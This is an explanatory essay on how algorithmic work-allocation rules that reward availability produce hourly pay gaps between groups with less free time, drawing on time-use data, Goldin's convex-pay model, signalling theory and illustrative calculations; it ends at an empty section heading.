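# How objectives that reward continuous availability create disparities in AI-managed work

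## Pay by the hour, allocation objectives and unequal free time

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or pay for human work. *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* (Tubaro, 2026) describes how delivery and ride-hailing platforms served as its testing ground and how ordinary employers now use it too. The software may involve artificial intelligence or only a few sorting rules, but in either case somebody has decided what it should favour when it assigns work. It may favour availability, meaning the hours and moments when a worker can take work, including how quickly they answer an offer. Availability varies a good deal from person to person. If the software rewards it steeply enough, groups with less free time earn less for each hour they work, even when the data are accurate and the software has no information about group membership.

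Suppose two couriers, Dana and Luis, ride equally fast. Each can complete three deliveries an hour and earns €6 per delivery. Dana works 30 daytime hours a week and cannot work evenings. Luis works the same 30 hours plus 20 in the evening. Orders come in at five an hour during the day, one fewer than the two could handle together, and at two and a half an hour in the evening.

At first the software splits the daytime orders evenly. Then the company changes one rule so that the courier who has offered the most hours that week gets first pick and the other gets what is left. Luis now makes three deliveries an hour during the day and Dana makes two.

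| | Dana (30 hours) | Luis (50 hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, pay per hour | €15.00 | €15.00 | €0 |
| Even split, pay per week | €450 | €750 | €300 |
| Most available first, pay per hour | €12.00 | €16.80 | €4.80 |
| Most available first, pay per week | €360 | €840 | €480 |

Customers receive 200 deliveries a week under both rules, and Dana has not become any slower.

A system's allocation objective is the quantity it is built to maximise when it assigns work and sets the terms. The company has in effect added Luis's long hours to that objective through an availability score, a number that ranks workers by hours, attendance, acceptance of offers or speed of reply.

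Pay is linear under the even split, where every hour earns the same, and convex under the ranking, where people who work longer earn more per hour. Economists measure this with the hours elasticity of pay, the percentage rise in pay that goes with a one per cent rise in hours. An elasticity of 1 means pay is linear, and anything above 1 means it is convex. Luis, who works 67 per cent more hours than Dana, earns 67 per cent more under the even split and 133 per cent more under the ranking.

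Convex pay is much older than software. The economist Claudia Goldin traces it to jobs with low substitutability, where one worker cannot easily take over from another without loss of output. Dana and Luis could easily swap parcels, so that explanation does not obviously fit them.

The table also shows two gaps that people often confuse. The hourly gap is the difference between two groups in pay per hour worked. The total gap is the difference in total pay, which also reflects how many hours each group works. The even split leaves a total gap of €300 but no hourly gap. The ranking creates an hourly gap of €4.80 and also widens the total gap. Real part-time workers tend to face both gaps. The OECD brief *Gender gaps in paid and unpaid work* (2025) reports that part-time work usually pays less per hour and also reduces annual earnings through fewer hours and weeks.

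Even the hourly pay gap depends on which hours are counted. Dana's 30 hours include time spent waiting for orders. If the company counts only the time couriers spend carrying a parcel, both earn €18 an hour and its records show no gap, though counting this way doesn't raise Dana's pay.

Long hours are only one part of availability. A score could also count evening hours double, or favour people who answer within a minute or accept short-notice work, meaning work offered no earlier than the day before it must be done. Rules like these can create a gap in hourly pay between two people who work the same number of hours.

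### Data, target and reward

Suppose most couriers in Dana's position are women, most in Luis's position are men, and the company's payroll shows a pay gap between the sexes. The gap could have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

The data could be inaccurate or biased. For example, customers may give women lower ratings for the same service, or the app may wrongly record workers as late on streets with poor phone reception. The remedy is to correct the records or stop using them.

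The company could have chosen a bad target. For example, it might want parcels to arrive on time but tell the software to maximise the minutes couriers keep the app open, because minutes are easy to count. Even perfect records of app minutes would not fix this, because the company would still need to measure whether parcels arrive on time.

Suppose the company does need riders in the evening, the log correctly records that Luis rides then, and his reward is first pick of the daytime orders. Dana still loses €3 an hour on daytime work that she does as well as he does. A supplement of €4.50 for each evening hour would bring Luis to the same €840 a week and leave Dana at €15 an hour. The company would pay for the supplement, whereas under the ranking the money comes out of Dana's earnings. Her loss comes from how the reward is structured. This section examines that structure, which is how steeply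 work and pay rise with availability, and over which hours.

In practice, a bad target is hard to distinguish from a badly shaped reward. If Luis would have worked evenings anyway, the company gains nothing by giving him first pick, and a critic could fairly say that the software is maximising the wrong thing. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the company gains from the reward.

Removing prejudice from the software does not solve this problem. Managers disagree about whether such tools reduce bias. In the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary of an employer survey, US managers commonly thought that they do, while managers in Europe and Japan leaned towards no effect or an increase. Either way, Dana loses a fifth of her pay because the ranking applies the same rule to both couriers.

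European lawyers call a neutral rule indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The related doctrine in US law is disparate impact. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, that EU equality law covers grounds such as sex, age and ethnicity but has no safeguard against algorithmic bias related to employment type. Whether a rule that disadvantages people with short or fixed hours counts as indirect discrimination therefore depends partly on whether those people disproportionately belong to a protected group.

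### Who has less time to offer

Time diaries give the most direct evidence. In the United States, interviewers telephone a sample of people and ask what they did the previous day, activity by activity. The figures below, for employed adults in 2025, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in primary activities for the civilian population*. They are averages over all seven days of the week, so the hours of paid work look low.

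| Hours per day | Women, youngest child under 6 | Men, youngest child under 6 | Women, no child under 18 | Men, no child under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 4.82 | 5.70 | 5.14 | 5.70 |
| Care of household members | 2.37 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Household activities | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| Leisure and sport | 2.97 | 3.37 | 4.18 | 4.84 |

Employed men do 5.70 hours of paid work a day whether or not they live with a small child. Employed women with a child under six do 53 minutes less paid work a day than employed men with a child that age, and 50 minutes more care. The two differences are nearly equal, but the diary data come from different people at one point in time, so they cannot show that the care caused the shorter hours.

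Diaries of this kind probably understate how much children restrict availability, because they record only the main activity. A father who cooks with a toddler in the kitchen is cooking, as far as the table above is concerned, yet he could not leave to deliver a parcel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) has a separate measure for this. Adults who live with a child under 13 spend 5.1 hours a day with a child in their care while they do something else. Among those with a child under six the figure is 4.2 hours on weekdays and 7.7 hours on weekend days, so a score that favours weekend shifts hits these parents when they are least free. (The survey is not perfect. It covered about 6,100 people in 2025 and lost six weeks of autumn diaries to the federal government shutdown.)

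Housework such as laundry can wait until after a shift, so it limits availability less than care that happens at a fixed time, such as school pick-up. Routine housework makes up more than 70 per cent of unpaid time in several European countries, according to Euronews (2025), which drew on OECD data. Total unpaid hours are therefore a rough guide to availability, and the timing of care probably matters more.

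Across the OECD, women do almost twice as much unpaid work as men, but the gap varies widely between countries. The OECD's *Persistent gender gaps in paid and unpaid work* puts it at more than 200 minutes a day in Mexico, Portugal and Türkiye and below 60 in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Some of the time-use diaries behind these figures are very old (Portugal's date from 1999), so the ranking of countries is less reliable than the general finding that women do more unpaid work.

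More recent European figures come from *Sharing care, closing gender gaps* (2026), for which EIGE, the EU's gender equality agency, surveyed more than 65,000 people online in late 2024. Roughly equal shares of women and men (24 and 21 per cent) look after their own children under 12, but 41 per cent of these women spend more than 35 hours a week on it, against 20 per cent of the men. In Spain the figures are 56 and 29 per cent, and in Denmark 20 and 19. Men are also more likely to get weekly unpaid help from relatives, friends or neighbours (37 per cent against 28), which presumably makes it much easier to accept work offered at short notice. These figures are people's own estimates, which are less reliable than time diaries.

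*Unseen Efforts* (Ahmed and Hegewisch, 2026) found that the gap between women and men in unpaid care narrowed in the United States between 2018 and 2024, though women still spent 2.5 hours a day on it in 2024 and men 1.6. Asian and Hispanic women reported the most. The gap was considerably narrower among full-time workers, but this may not be good news, since it could also appear if the women with the most care to do had already left full-time work.

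Statistics on readiness to work at short notice are scarce. The nearest official measure comes from the definition of unemployment, which requires a jobless person to be available to start work at short notice. Women meet the definition's conditions less often than men, and the OECD attributes this to women's share of care and housework. Starting a new job differs from accepting a shift the same night, but the obstacle is similar.

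Many men also have constrained hours, and many people's constraints have nothing to do with children. The EU has 53 million informal carers, according to Eleonora Meleti, a member of the European Parliament, in The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers call for urgent action against gender care gap in Europe* (2026). Illness, disability and study are common reasons for part-time work. Someone on dialysis has fixed appointments every week, an observant Jew cannot ride on Friday night, and a person with a second job already works some of the hours that an availability score would reward. Most of the research concerns gender because statistical offices routinely record sex but seldom record these other circumstances.

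### How common the software is

Estimates of the share of people working under algorithmic management range from about 10% to 90%, depending on the question and who answers it.

The highest figures come from employers. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool, including ones that allocate schedules, assign clients to workers, track location or keep a leaderboard. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers reported at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes collecting data about workers without processing the data. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of managers reported tools that instruct workers, the category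 that includes scheduling and client assignment.

Workers reported much less in a telephone survey of 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries, described in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked about decisions that automatic systems make with little or no human input. Twenty-four per cent of workers said that a system allocates their shifts, and 21 per cent said that one allocates their tasks. Thirteen per cent said they receive automatic points or prizes for meeting targets, and 7 per cent said they could lose shifts automatically if their performance score fell too low. Automatic shift allocation was most common in Spain, at 32 per cent, and least common in Greece and Bulgaria, at 10 per cent.

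The newest figure for scheduling is lower still. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey by the EU's agency for working conditions, 19 per cent of employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent that one allocates their tasks and 10 per cent that one determines their working hours. The two surveys give similar figures for tasks but very different ones for hours, perhaps because of the wording. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked about shifts that reach workers automatically "via a digital device", and some people may have said yes because they receive a human-written roster on their phone. If so, the true share of employees whose hours are set by a program is nearer to one in ten than one in four.

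De Micheli and colleagues used the same 2024 survey as Eurofound and estimate that 42.3 per cent of workers are affected by some form of algorithmic management. They expect this share to reach 55.5 per cent in the medium term. They also cite a survey of firms in which only 14.5 per cent said they used algorithmic management, and they advise caution with all these figures.

These surveys show that software makes such decisions for a large minority of European workers. The questions behind the figures did not cover what the software maximises, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many people work under a rule that rewards availability. Companies sometimes disclose that they use such a rule. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) notes that Taskrabbit, a marketplace for household jobs, tells its workers that their availability affects whether they appear in clients'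 searches.

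## Why long or particular hours can pay more per hour

Claudia Goldin gave the best-known explanation of convex pay in *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014). American women had overtaken men in education and had come much closer to them in work experience, yet in 2010 the median woman in full-time work earned 77 per cent of what the median man earned. Goldin argued that much of the remaining gap exists because many employers, for business reasons, pay disproportionately for long hours and for hours at particular times.

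### Goldin's model

A worker in the model puts in a share λ of full time, so λ = 1 is a full-time week and λ = 0.5 is half of one. Each job has an output per unit of time, k, and a threshold, λ∗, which is the share of full time a worker must exceed for the job to go smoothly. It also has a loss, δ, which is the fraction of output that disappears when the worker does not exceed the threshold. Output Q is then:

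- Q = λk if λ > λ∗
- Q = λk(1 − δ) if λ ≤ λ∗

Above the threshold, a worker's output is proportional to time, but at or below it, the worker produces less in every hour they work.

The loss occurs because workers can't easily substitute for each other. Suppose a client phones a law firm in the afternoon, but the lawyer who knows the case works only in the mornings. A colleague could take the call, but somebody would have to brief them first, and the client may not want to deal with a stranger. This makes even the lawyer's morning hours less valuable to the firm. Missing meetings has a similar effect, because the lawyer doesn't learn what the others learned there. Goldin concludes that neither the number of hours nor their timing earns a premium when workers are perfect substitutes and can hand over work without any loss. Two half-time workers then produce as much as one full-time worker,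 whereas they produce half as much if δ = 0.5 and the threshold is above half time.

An example with invented numbers shows how this makes pay convex. A lawyer can work for any of three employers, of the kind that Goldin (2015), in *How to Achieve Gender Equality in Pay*, uses to explain the model to general readers:

- Job 1 is at a large law firm, with k = 100, δ = 0.5 and λ∗ = 0.8.
- Job 2 is in the legal department of a company, with k = 80, δ = 0.25 and λ∗ = 0.5.
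- The linear job is at a government agency, with k = 70 and no loss at any hours.

Each employer pays lawyers exactly what they produce.

| Share of full time (λ) | Pay in job 1 (law firm) | Pay in job 2 (legal department) | Pay in the linear job (agency) | Best pay per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **100** | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 35 | **56** | 49 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 24 | **28** | 70 |

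A full-time lawyer earns the most at the law firm, a lawyer working 70 per cent of full time earns the most in the legal department, and a lawyer working 40 per cent earns the most at the agency. If the full-time lawyer's pay is set at 100, the other two earn 56 and 28. Moving from 40 to 70 per cent of full time raises a lawyer's hours by 75 per cent and pay by 100 per cent. Moving from 70 per cent to full time raises hours by 43 per cent and pay by 79 per cent.

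Within each of these jobs, however, a lawyer above the threshold earns the same for every hour. Someone at the law firm who goes from 90 to 100 per cent of full time gets 11 per cent more pay for 11 per cent more hours. The premium comes from being able to hold the law firm job. If a lawyer drops from 81 to 80 per cent of full time, they fall below the firm's threshold and move to the legal department to limit the loss, and their pay falls from 81 to 64.

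The moves also hide part of the penalty. The lawyer on 70 per cent of full time earns 80 per unit of time, a fifth less than the full-timer, but would earn 50 if they had stayed at the law firm. Anyone who compares the pay of the lawyers working at each employer will therefore underestimate how severely the law firm penalises short hours, because the people who would lose most have already left.

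Goldin lets λ represent which hours someone works as well as how many. An employee who leaves at 11 in the morning for two hours and makes them up in the evening has worked a full day, but may still be worth less to the firm than one who worked when everyone else did.

No employer in this model is prejudiced. Workers accept lower hourly pay in exchange for a flexible schedule, which some workers want and some employers can provide more cheaply than others. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential. The argument depends on δ being a real loss of output, but Goldin never measures δ directly. Her evidence comes from pay and from descriptions of what people do in different jobs.

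### Where long hours pay more

In the broadest test, Goldin used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2009 to 2011 to study the roughly 95 occupations in which men earned the most. For each occupation, Goldin calculated a residual gender gap, the difference in annual earnings between women and men of the same age, race and education who work the same hours and weeks. Among full-time workers with degrees, women earned about 20 per cent less than comparable men in business and finance and about 10 per cent less in technology and science.

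Goldin then estimated the hours elasticity of pay in each occupation, and the residual gap tended to be larger where the elasticity was higher. Law and almost half of the business occupations had an elasticity above 1, meaning that pay rose more than proportionally with hours. In technology and science, this was true only of actuaries. People misreport their hours, which pushes such estimates down, so this pay pattern may be more common than estimated.

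Goldin tested whether substitutability explained the pattern using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. She chose five measures that seemed relevant, including how often workers face strict deadlines, how much contact they have with other people and how free they are to make decisions. Occupations that scored high on the five together tended to have larger gender gaps (a correlation of −0.46 with women's relative pay), but the scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between occupations. Pharmacists fit these measures poorly, because health workers in general have a lot of contact with patients and wide discretion, yet pharmacists have one of the smallest gender gaps of any well-paid occupation.

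Comparisons across occupations can mislead for many other reasons, so Goldin also followed people with the same training. One group was about 2,500 people who took an MBA at the University of Chicago between 1990 and 2006. Women and men earned almost the same at first. Ten to sixteen years later, the women had spent an average of about one year out of work and earned 55 per cent of what the men earned. Three factors accounted for 84 per cent of the earnings gap: training before and during the degree (24 per cent), career breaks and experience (30) and weekly hours (30). Most of the earnings lost to career breaks came from having taken any break, however short.

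The MBA figures measure the total earnings gap, which shorter hours would widen even if pay were proportional to hours. The data on lawyers provide a better test of convexity because the survey recorded hours more accurately. Goldin used data on people who graduated from the University of Michigan Law School between 1982 and 1991 and answered questionnaires five and fifteen years later. After fifteen years, the women earned 58 per cent of what the men earned. When Goldin adjusted for hours and weeks worked that year, the figure rose to 81 per cent, and when she also adjusted for job history, it rose to 88 per cent.

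Five years after graduation the hours elasticity was 0.76, so pay was not yet convex. By year 15 it had risen to 1.34. At that elasticity, a lawyer who works 60 hours a week earns 72 per cent more than one who works 40, or 15 per cent more per hour. Adjusting for job history lowers the estimate to 1.16 and the hourly premium to 7 per cent. The lower estimate is only about two standard errors above 1, so it is much weaker evidence of convex pay. Goldin objects that job history partly results from the same constraints (a lawyer with small children might take a part-time post, for example), so adjusting for it removes some of the effect under study.

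The long-hours lawyers also had different jobs from the short-hours ones.

| Michigan lawyers, 15 years after graduation | 10–34 hours a week | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women as a share of the group (%) | 83.0 | 35.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Partners, among those in law firms (%) | 31.1 | 49.0 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| Time spent on Fortune 500 clients, among those in law firms (%) | 18.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

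This is roughly what we would expect from the three-employer example, with lawyers sorting themselves into positions by the hours they can work. Lawyers in firms also reported hourly fees about 4 per cent higher for every 10 per cent more hours they worked. Clients evidently paid more for the lawyers who worked longer, but we can't tell from billing rates whether they were paying for constant availability, greater experience or greater talent.

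In pharmacy, by contrast, pay became almost linear in hours. In 1970 most American pharmacists worked in independent pharmacies, often with a male owner and a female part-time assistant. By the time Goldin wrote, most worked for large chains and hospitals. Drugs and procedures had become standard, and computer systems held customers' records, so a pharmacist could take over from a colleague in the middle of a transaction. Male pharmacists worked about nine hours a week more than female pharmacists and earned more in total, but after adjusting for hours, women earned 93 to 95 per cent as much as men. More than 40 per cent of female pharmacists with children worked part time from their early thirties to about 50, with almost no loss of hourly pay.

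Goldin found no law or anti-discrimination policy that had brought this about, and little sign that employers were responding to demand for family-friendly jobs. But pharmacists became easier to substitute for one another during the same period in which far fewer of them owned a pharmacy. Owners, who were mostly men, had earned profits on top of their pay for working, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if handing over customers had remained just as hard.

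### Long hours as a signal

An older theory explains the same premium without assuming that short hours reduce output. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied large law firms, where junior lawyers called associates compete to become partners and partners share the firm's income. If one partner slacks, the others earn less, so partners want to promote people who will keep working hard once they have a share. They cannot observe that directly, so they look at associates' billable hours. Associates know this and work longer than they otherwise would.

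Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Nora and Omar are equally good lawyers, but working late bothers Omar more. Working one extra hour a week until promotion would take up free time that Nora values at €10,000 and Omar at €20,000. It would bring the firm €5,000. A share in a partnership full of people like Nora is worth €300,000 more than the best alternative. If the firm demands ten extra hours a week, both will apply, and the partners can't tell them apart. If it demands sixteen, Omar won't apply, because he would give up €320,000 worth of free time. Nora would give up €160,000 worth, so she would still gain by applying.

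Those sixteen hours produced €80,000 for the firm and cost Nora twice as much. Everyone could be better off if the partners knew what type each associate was. Economists call this a rat race, in which people work too much because their hours reveal something about them, even when the hours are not worth the effort. Landers and colleagues found support for the theory, but they collected data from only two large law firms.

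The theory matters for people with little free time because the partners would turn Omar away whatever the reason for his reluctance. He may be lazy, or he may have a daughter to collect at six and work as hard as Nora during the hours he has.

Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, offer an explanation in which long hours are less wasteful. In their model, neither the firm nor the new associates know who would make a good partner, and the only way to find out is to give associates a lot of work and see how they do. The firm also learns more if it replaces associates who don't do well enough with new ones, which is why such firms combine heavy workloads with a rule that people either win promotion or leave. The long hours may be worthwhile because a talented partner produces much more than a merely competent one.

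As evidence, Barlevy and Neal look at lawyers with about ten years' experience in private firms. Those who leave private practice or the path to partnership work considerably fewer hours, and their hourly pay often goes up. The three-employer example predicts instead that somebody who moves to a less demanding job will earn less per hour. The rise makes sense if working long hours was a condition of being considered for partnership, and these lawyers are no longer being considered.

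The Michigan figures fit this view too. Pay was not convex at year 5, when many of the lawyers would still have been associates, but became convex by year 15, when the winners had become partners. A signal or an audition would produce this delay, because people work the long hours first and are rewarded later. Goldin's equation does not include this delay. A defender of Goldin could answer that junior lawyers rarely have clients of their own, so δ is small at first and grows as clients come to depend on one person.

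The link between hours and pay may be weaker among established partners. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey in which higher-earning partners were mainly those who brought in more business and charged higher rates, and billable hours alone did not predict higher pay. In a separate survey, more than half of the youngest associates said they would give up some salary for fewer billable hours. A firm that used hours only to measure output would have good reason to accept that trade, but a firm that uses hours to screen people has a reason to refuse it, because the associates who would take it are the ones it wants to screen out.

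### Whether very long hours produce more

If the premium for long hours pays for output, those hours have to produce a lot of it. Few employers can say what a professional produces in an hour, so good measurements are scarce. Some of the clearest data come from British munitions factories during the First World War, where most workers earned piece rates and the factory counted what each group made. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed figures that government investigators collected there, mostly in 1916.

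The main data are 122 weekly observations on four groups: about 100 women who turned fuze parts on lathes, 40 women who cut screw threads, 56 men on heavy work and 15 teenage boys on light work. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, it rose more and more slowly until it peaked at about 63. Workers made about as much in 56 hours as in 70.

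Pencavel also found that, for the same number of weekly hours, output was about 10 per cent lower when people worked on Sunday instead of having a day of rest. By these estimates, a six-day week of 48 hours produced slightly more than a seven-day week of 70. In a later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel used data on munition workers to examine whether a long week also reduces output in the weeks that follow, because people have had too little time to recover.

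The samples are small, and workers making shells in wartime may have pushed themselves harder than usual. The figures also leave out people who were too ill from long hours to come in, so they may understate the effect of fatigue. A bigger problem for this question is that the work was easy to divide, since nobody had to be briefed before taking over a lathe. Pencavel's figures therefore describe what happens when δ is close to zero, where output per hour is flat up to about 49 hours and then falls. They show how much output lost to fatigue must be offset before very long hours can justify a premium. A lawyer may concentrate poorly in the sixtieth hour, but that hour can still be valuable if the client needs an answer that evening.

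Erin Reid, who researches organisations, studied professionals at a global consulting firm for *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (2015). The firm had invited research because it thought it was losing women faster than men. Reid interviewed 82 of its consultants in the United States, 64 of them men, and had access to performance reviews and personnel records. The firm expected consultants to travel at a moment's notice and put clients before everything else, and its ideal was an 80-hour week.

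Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers* describes how some of the men at the firm worked 50 to 60 hours a week, chose local clients to avoid travel, and made time for their families without telling anyone. Reid calls this passing. These men received the same excellent reviews and promotions as colleagues who worked 80 hours. Other men, and most of the women, openly asked for lighter schedules. The firm agreed but cut their pay, then gave them worse reviews and fewer promotions, whatever their sex. About half of the men and half of the women were content with the firm's demands, so the sexes differed more in how they sought lighter schedules than in whether they wanted them.

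If the extra 20 or 30 hours had produced much that the firm could see, the men who skipped them should have received worse reviews. Reid's findings suggest, but do not prove, that the firm was rewarding the appearance of constant availability. Reviews reflect managers' opinions rather than measured output, and this is one firm with a small number of women. The men who passed may also have remained available in the way that mattered, by answering the phone whenever a client called. One senior manager arranged his work so that he could ski up to five days a week and still be there for his clients, who liked him. In Goldin's terms, his λ may have been high even though his hours were short. But Reid thought the firm would have fired him if he had formally asked for this arrangement, and a firm that cared only about whether clients got their answers would have had no reason to do that.

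### Returns within and across occupations

The whole argument faces a statistical objection. If long hours pay more per hour, people across the workforce who work longer should have higher hourly pay, but comparisons of people in the same occupation mostly don't show this. Denning, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *The Return to Hours Worked within and across Occupations*, examined the question using 2016 American survey data on employees aged 25 to 55. They compared individuals first, then the averages of whole occupations.

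| What Denning and colleagues compared | Change in hourly pay with 10% more hours | Hours elasticity of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no adjustment | +2.4% | 1.24 |
| Similar individuals in the same occupation | −1.2% | 0.88 |
| Occupational averages, no adjustment | +23.5% | 3.35 |
| Occupational averages, adjusted for workers and tasks | +9.3% | 1.93 |

Within an occupation, people who work longer earn slightly less per hour. Part of this is an artefact of calculating hourly pay by dividing earnings by reported hours, which makes anyone who exaggerates their hours appear to earn less per hour. When Denning and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate was between zero and +1.5 per cent, which is still small. Across occupations, the relationship between hours and hourly pay is many times stronger, and it remains strong after adjusting for the kind of tasks involved. It also barely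 changes when the researchers follow the same people over time to account for fixed differences between individuals, which counts against the idea that able people simply end up in long-hours occupations.

Their explanation depends on the difference between the hours a job is expected to take and the hours somebody actually works. A salary reflects the expected hours, so a consultant who works 55 hours on a salary meant for 80 earns more per hour than a colleague on the same salary who works all 80. This is why longer hours go with lower hourly pay within a job. But to get that salary, the consultant had to take a job that demands 80 hours, or convince the firm that they were working them. Reid's passing men in effect received the higher hourly pay of jobs with longer expected hours without working those hours.

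This is close to Goldin's model, in which pay rises linearly with hours above each job's threshold and the premium comes from the choice of job. But the two accounts differ on where the gender pay gap arises. Goldin calculated that, among college graduates in full-time work, 58 to 68 per cent of the gap is between women and men in the same occupation. If hours earn almost no premium within occupations, it is hard to see how they could explain that part.

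A possible answer is that official occupation categories are too broad. "Lawyer" covers both a partner in a large firm and a solo practitioner who handles wills three days a week, so someone who moves from one to the other appears to stay in the same occupation despite changing jobs. Denning and colleagues suspect that jobs within an occupation differ in much the same way as occupations do, but they could not check because the survey has no finer job categories.

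How much of the gender pay gap hours can explain depends heavily on whether the adjustment is based on individuals' hours or on differences between occupations. Women in the sample earned about 22 per cent less per hour than men of the same age, race and education, and adjusting for each person's own hours hardly changes that. When Denning and colleagues instead used the relationship between hours and hourly pay across occupations, the gap almost vanished. When they also allowed for tasks, it was about 9 per cent. The near-zero figure is right only if women end up in lower-paid occupations because of the hours. If discrimination or a dislike of competition keeps them out of long-hours occupations, the calculation overstates the effect of hours. Denning and colleagues say the available data cannot settle which figure is correct.

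They also point to a study by Duchini and Van Effenterre of a French reform that changed school timetables and so reduced the time mothers needed for childcare. The mothers' working hours rose by 1 per cent on average and their hourly wages by 1.5 per cent. This is more persuasive than any of the comparisons above, because the reform changed how much time mothers had but not their talents or tastes. It suggests that lack of time was holding their wages down, though it does not show why employers pay more to people who have the time.

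Researchers have studied the timing of hours much less than their number. Like most others in this field, Denning and colleagues set timing aside, but they mention a finding by Cubas and others that people who work at the busiest times of day earn higher hourly wages.

### Output or visible commitment

Goldin's explanation and the signalling explanation can both be true of the same firm. A lawyer who answers a client at midnight helps the client and also impresses a partner. If the firm finds an easy way to hand clients over, δ shrinks, and on Goldin's account the premium should shrink with it. On the signalling account the premium would survive, because the partners would still not know who will work hard after promotion. If the firm instead finds a reliable way to measure what each lawyer contributes, it no longer needs to judge them by their hours, but Goldin's reason for the premium remains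 because some clients will still want a particular lawyer at a particular time.

Pharmacy looks like a case of the first kind, and Goldin treats it as one, but it does not cleanly separate the accounts. The signalling theory would also predict roughly linear pay for a pharmacist employed by a chain, who has no partnership to compete for and no colleagues whose income depends on the pharmacist's effort. Reid's findings on consultants are harder to reconcile with a premium for output alone, since managers failed to notice that a quarter or more of the supposed hours were missing.

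Other explanations don't fit on either side. Long hours are unpleasant, so employers may have to pay extra for them. Long-hours jobs may require scarce skills. People who work more may also learn faster and become more productive later. Each of these would make lawyers' pay convex in hours even if clients were happy to see any lawyer and partners never looked at timesheets.

People with limited time lose the same amount whatever the reason for the premium, but what the employer would lose by ending it depends heavily on that reason. If the premium pays for output, giving part-timers equal hourly pay costs the firm money until it reorganises the work. If it pays for visible commitment, the firm may lose little output, but it will need another way to decide whom to promote.

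Neither reason for a premium fits the couriers Dana and Luis. They can easily swap parcels, and the app already counts deliveries, so the company doesn't need to guess Luis's productivity from his long hours. If the ranking earns the company anything, it does so by getting riders to work in the evening.

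## How a neutral reward rule produces a gap between groups

Whatever an employer's reason for paying extra for long hours, the effect on two groups with different amounts of free time is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that software pays every worker by one formula:

- pay = c × h^β

Here h is weekly hours, β is the hours elasticity of pay and c is a constant that the employer sets to fit its budget. Weekly hours are the only information about the worker in the formula. Dividing the formula by h gives pay per hour, c × h^(β − 1), which is the same for everyone when β is 1 and rises with hours when β is above 1. Under the ranking that gave Luis first pick, the couriers' pay corresponded to a β of about 1.66.

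The calculations below assume that everyone produces the same amount per hour and that nobody changes their hours because of the rule. Both assumptions are doubtful and are dropped at the end of the section.

### Two groups under one formula

Groups A and B are the same size. Half of group A works 30 hours a week and half works 50, so the average is 40. Half of group B works 20 hours and half works 40, so the average is 30. The employer spends €15 for every hour worked, or €525 per worker per week on average. It adjusts c so that its spending stays the same whatever β is.

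| | β = 1 | β = 1.34 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, average weekly pay | €600 | €622 | €661 |
| Group B, average weekly pay | €450 | €428 | €389 |
| Group A, pay per hour | €15.00 | €15.55 | €16.53 |
| Group B, pay per hour | €15.00 | €14.26 | €12.96 |
| B's hourly pay as a share of A's | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| B's total pay as a share of A's | 75% | 69% | 59% |

The value 1.34 is Goldin's estimate for lawyers 15 years after graduation, and 2 stands for a very steep rule.

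At β = 1 the groups differ only in total pay. At β = 2 the average member of B loses €61 a week compared with linear pay, and the average member of A gains the same amount, because more of B's hours fall in short weeks. The same rule applies to both groups. A member of B who switched to 50 hours would earn what A's 50-hour workers earn, and B's 40-hour workers already earn more per hour (€15.56) than A's 30-hour workers (€11.67).

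There are two ways to calculate a group's hourly pay when checking a payroll for this gap. The table divides the group's total pay by its total hours. Averaging each person's hourly rate instead counts 20-hour workers as much as 40-hour workers, and puts B's hourly pay at 90 per cent of A's when β = 1.34 and 75 per cent when β = 2.

The hourly gap reverses if β is below 1. *Does the Gender Wage Gap Originate at Labor Market Entry?* (2026) found an elasticity of only about 0.2 for monthly pay in South Korea. With that value, group B would earn 94 per cent of A's total pay but 25 per cent more per hour. The Korean men in the study worked more overtime than the women (5.0 hours a week against 3.3) and were paid little for it, so dividing pay by hours lowered the men's relative wages. The women earned about 3 per cent less per hour than the men, but about 6 per cent less per month than men who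 reported the same hours. An hourly gap can therefore understate the disparity when extra hours are poorly paid.

In Germany, too, long hours do not always bring higher earnings. *Long Working Hours and Earnings in Germany* (Ohlert and Leiße, 2025) reports that employees with long hours earn 18 per cent less per hour and 5 per cent less per month than those on normal full-time hours. Many of the employees with long hours are men in jobs such as driving and farm work, and differences in occupation, position and training explain much of the shortfall.

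So β describes a particular job or pay rule, and a figure for a whole country combines many rules. Even within one job, β may vary with the number of hours worked. *Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) uses hours and wage growth to test a statistical method, and describes their relationship in the research literature as nonlinear and varying between workers. It also cites a model by Dora Gicheva in which long hours bring disproportionate wage growth later. Under such a rule, two groups could start with equal hourly pay and later be paid unequally.

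### Separating hours from convexity

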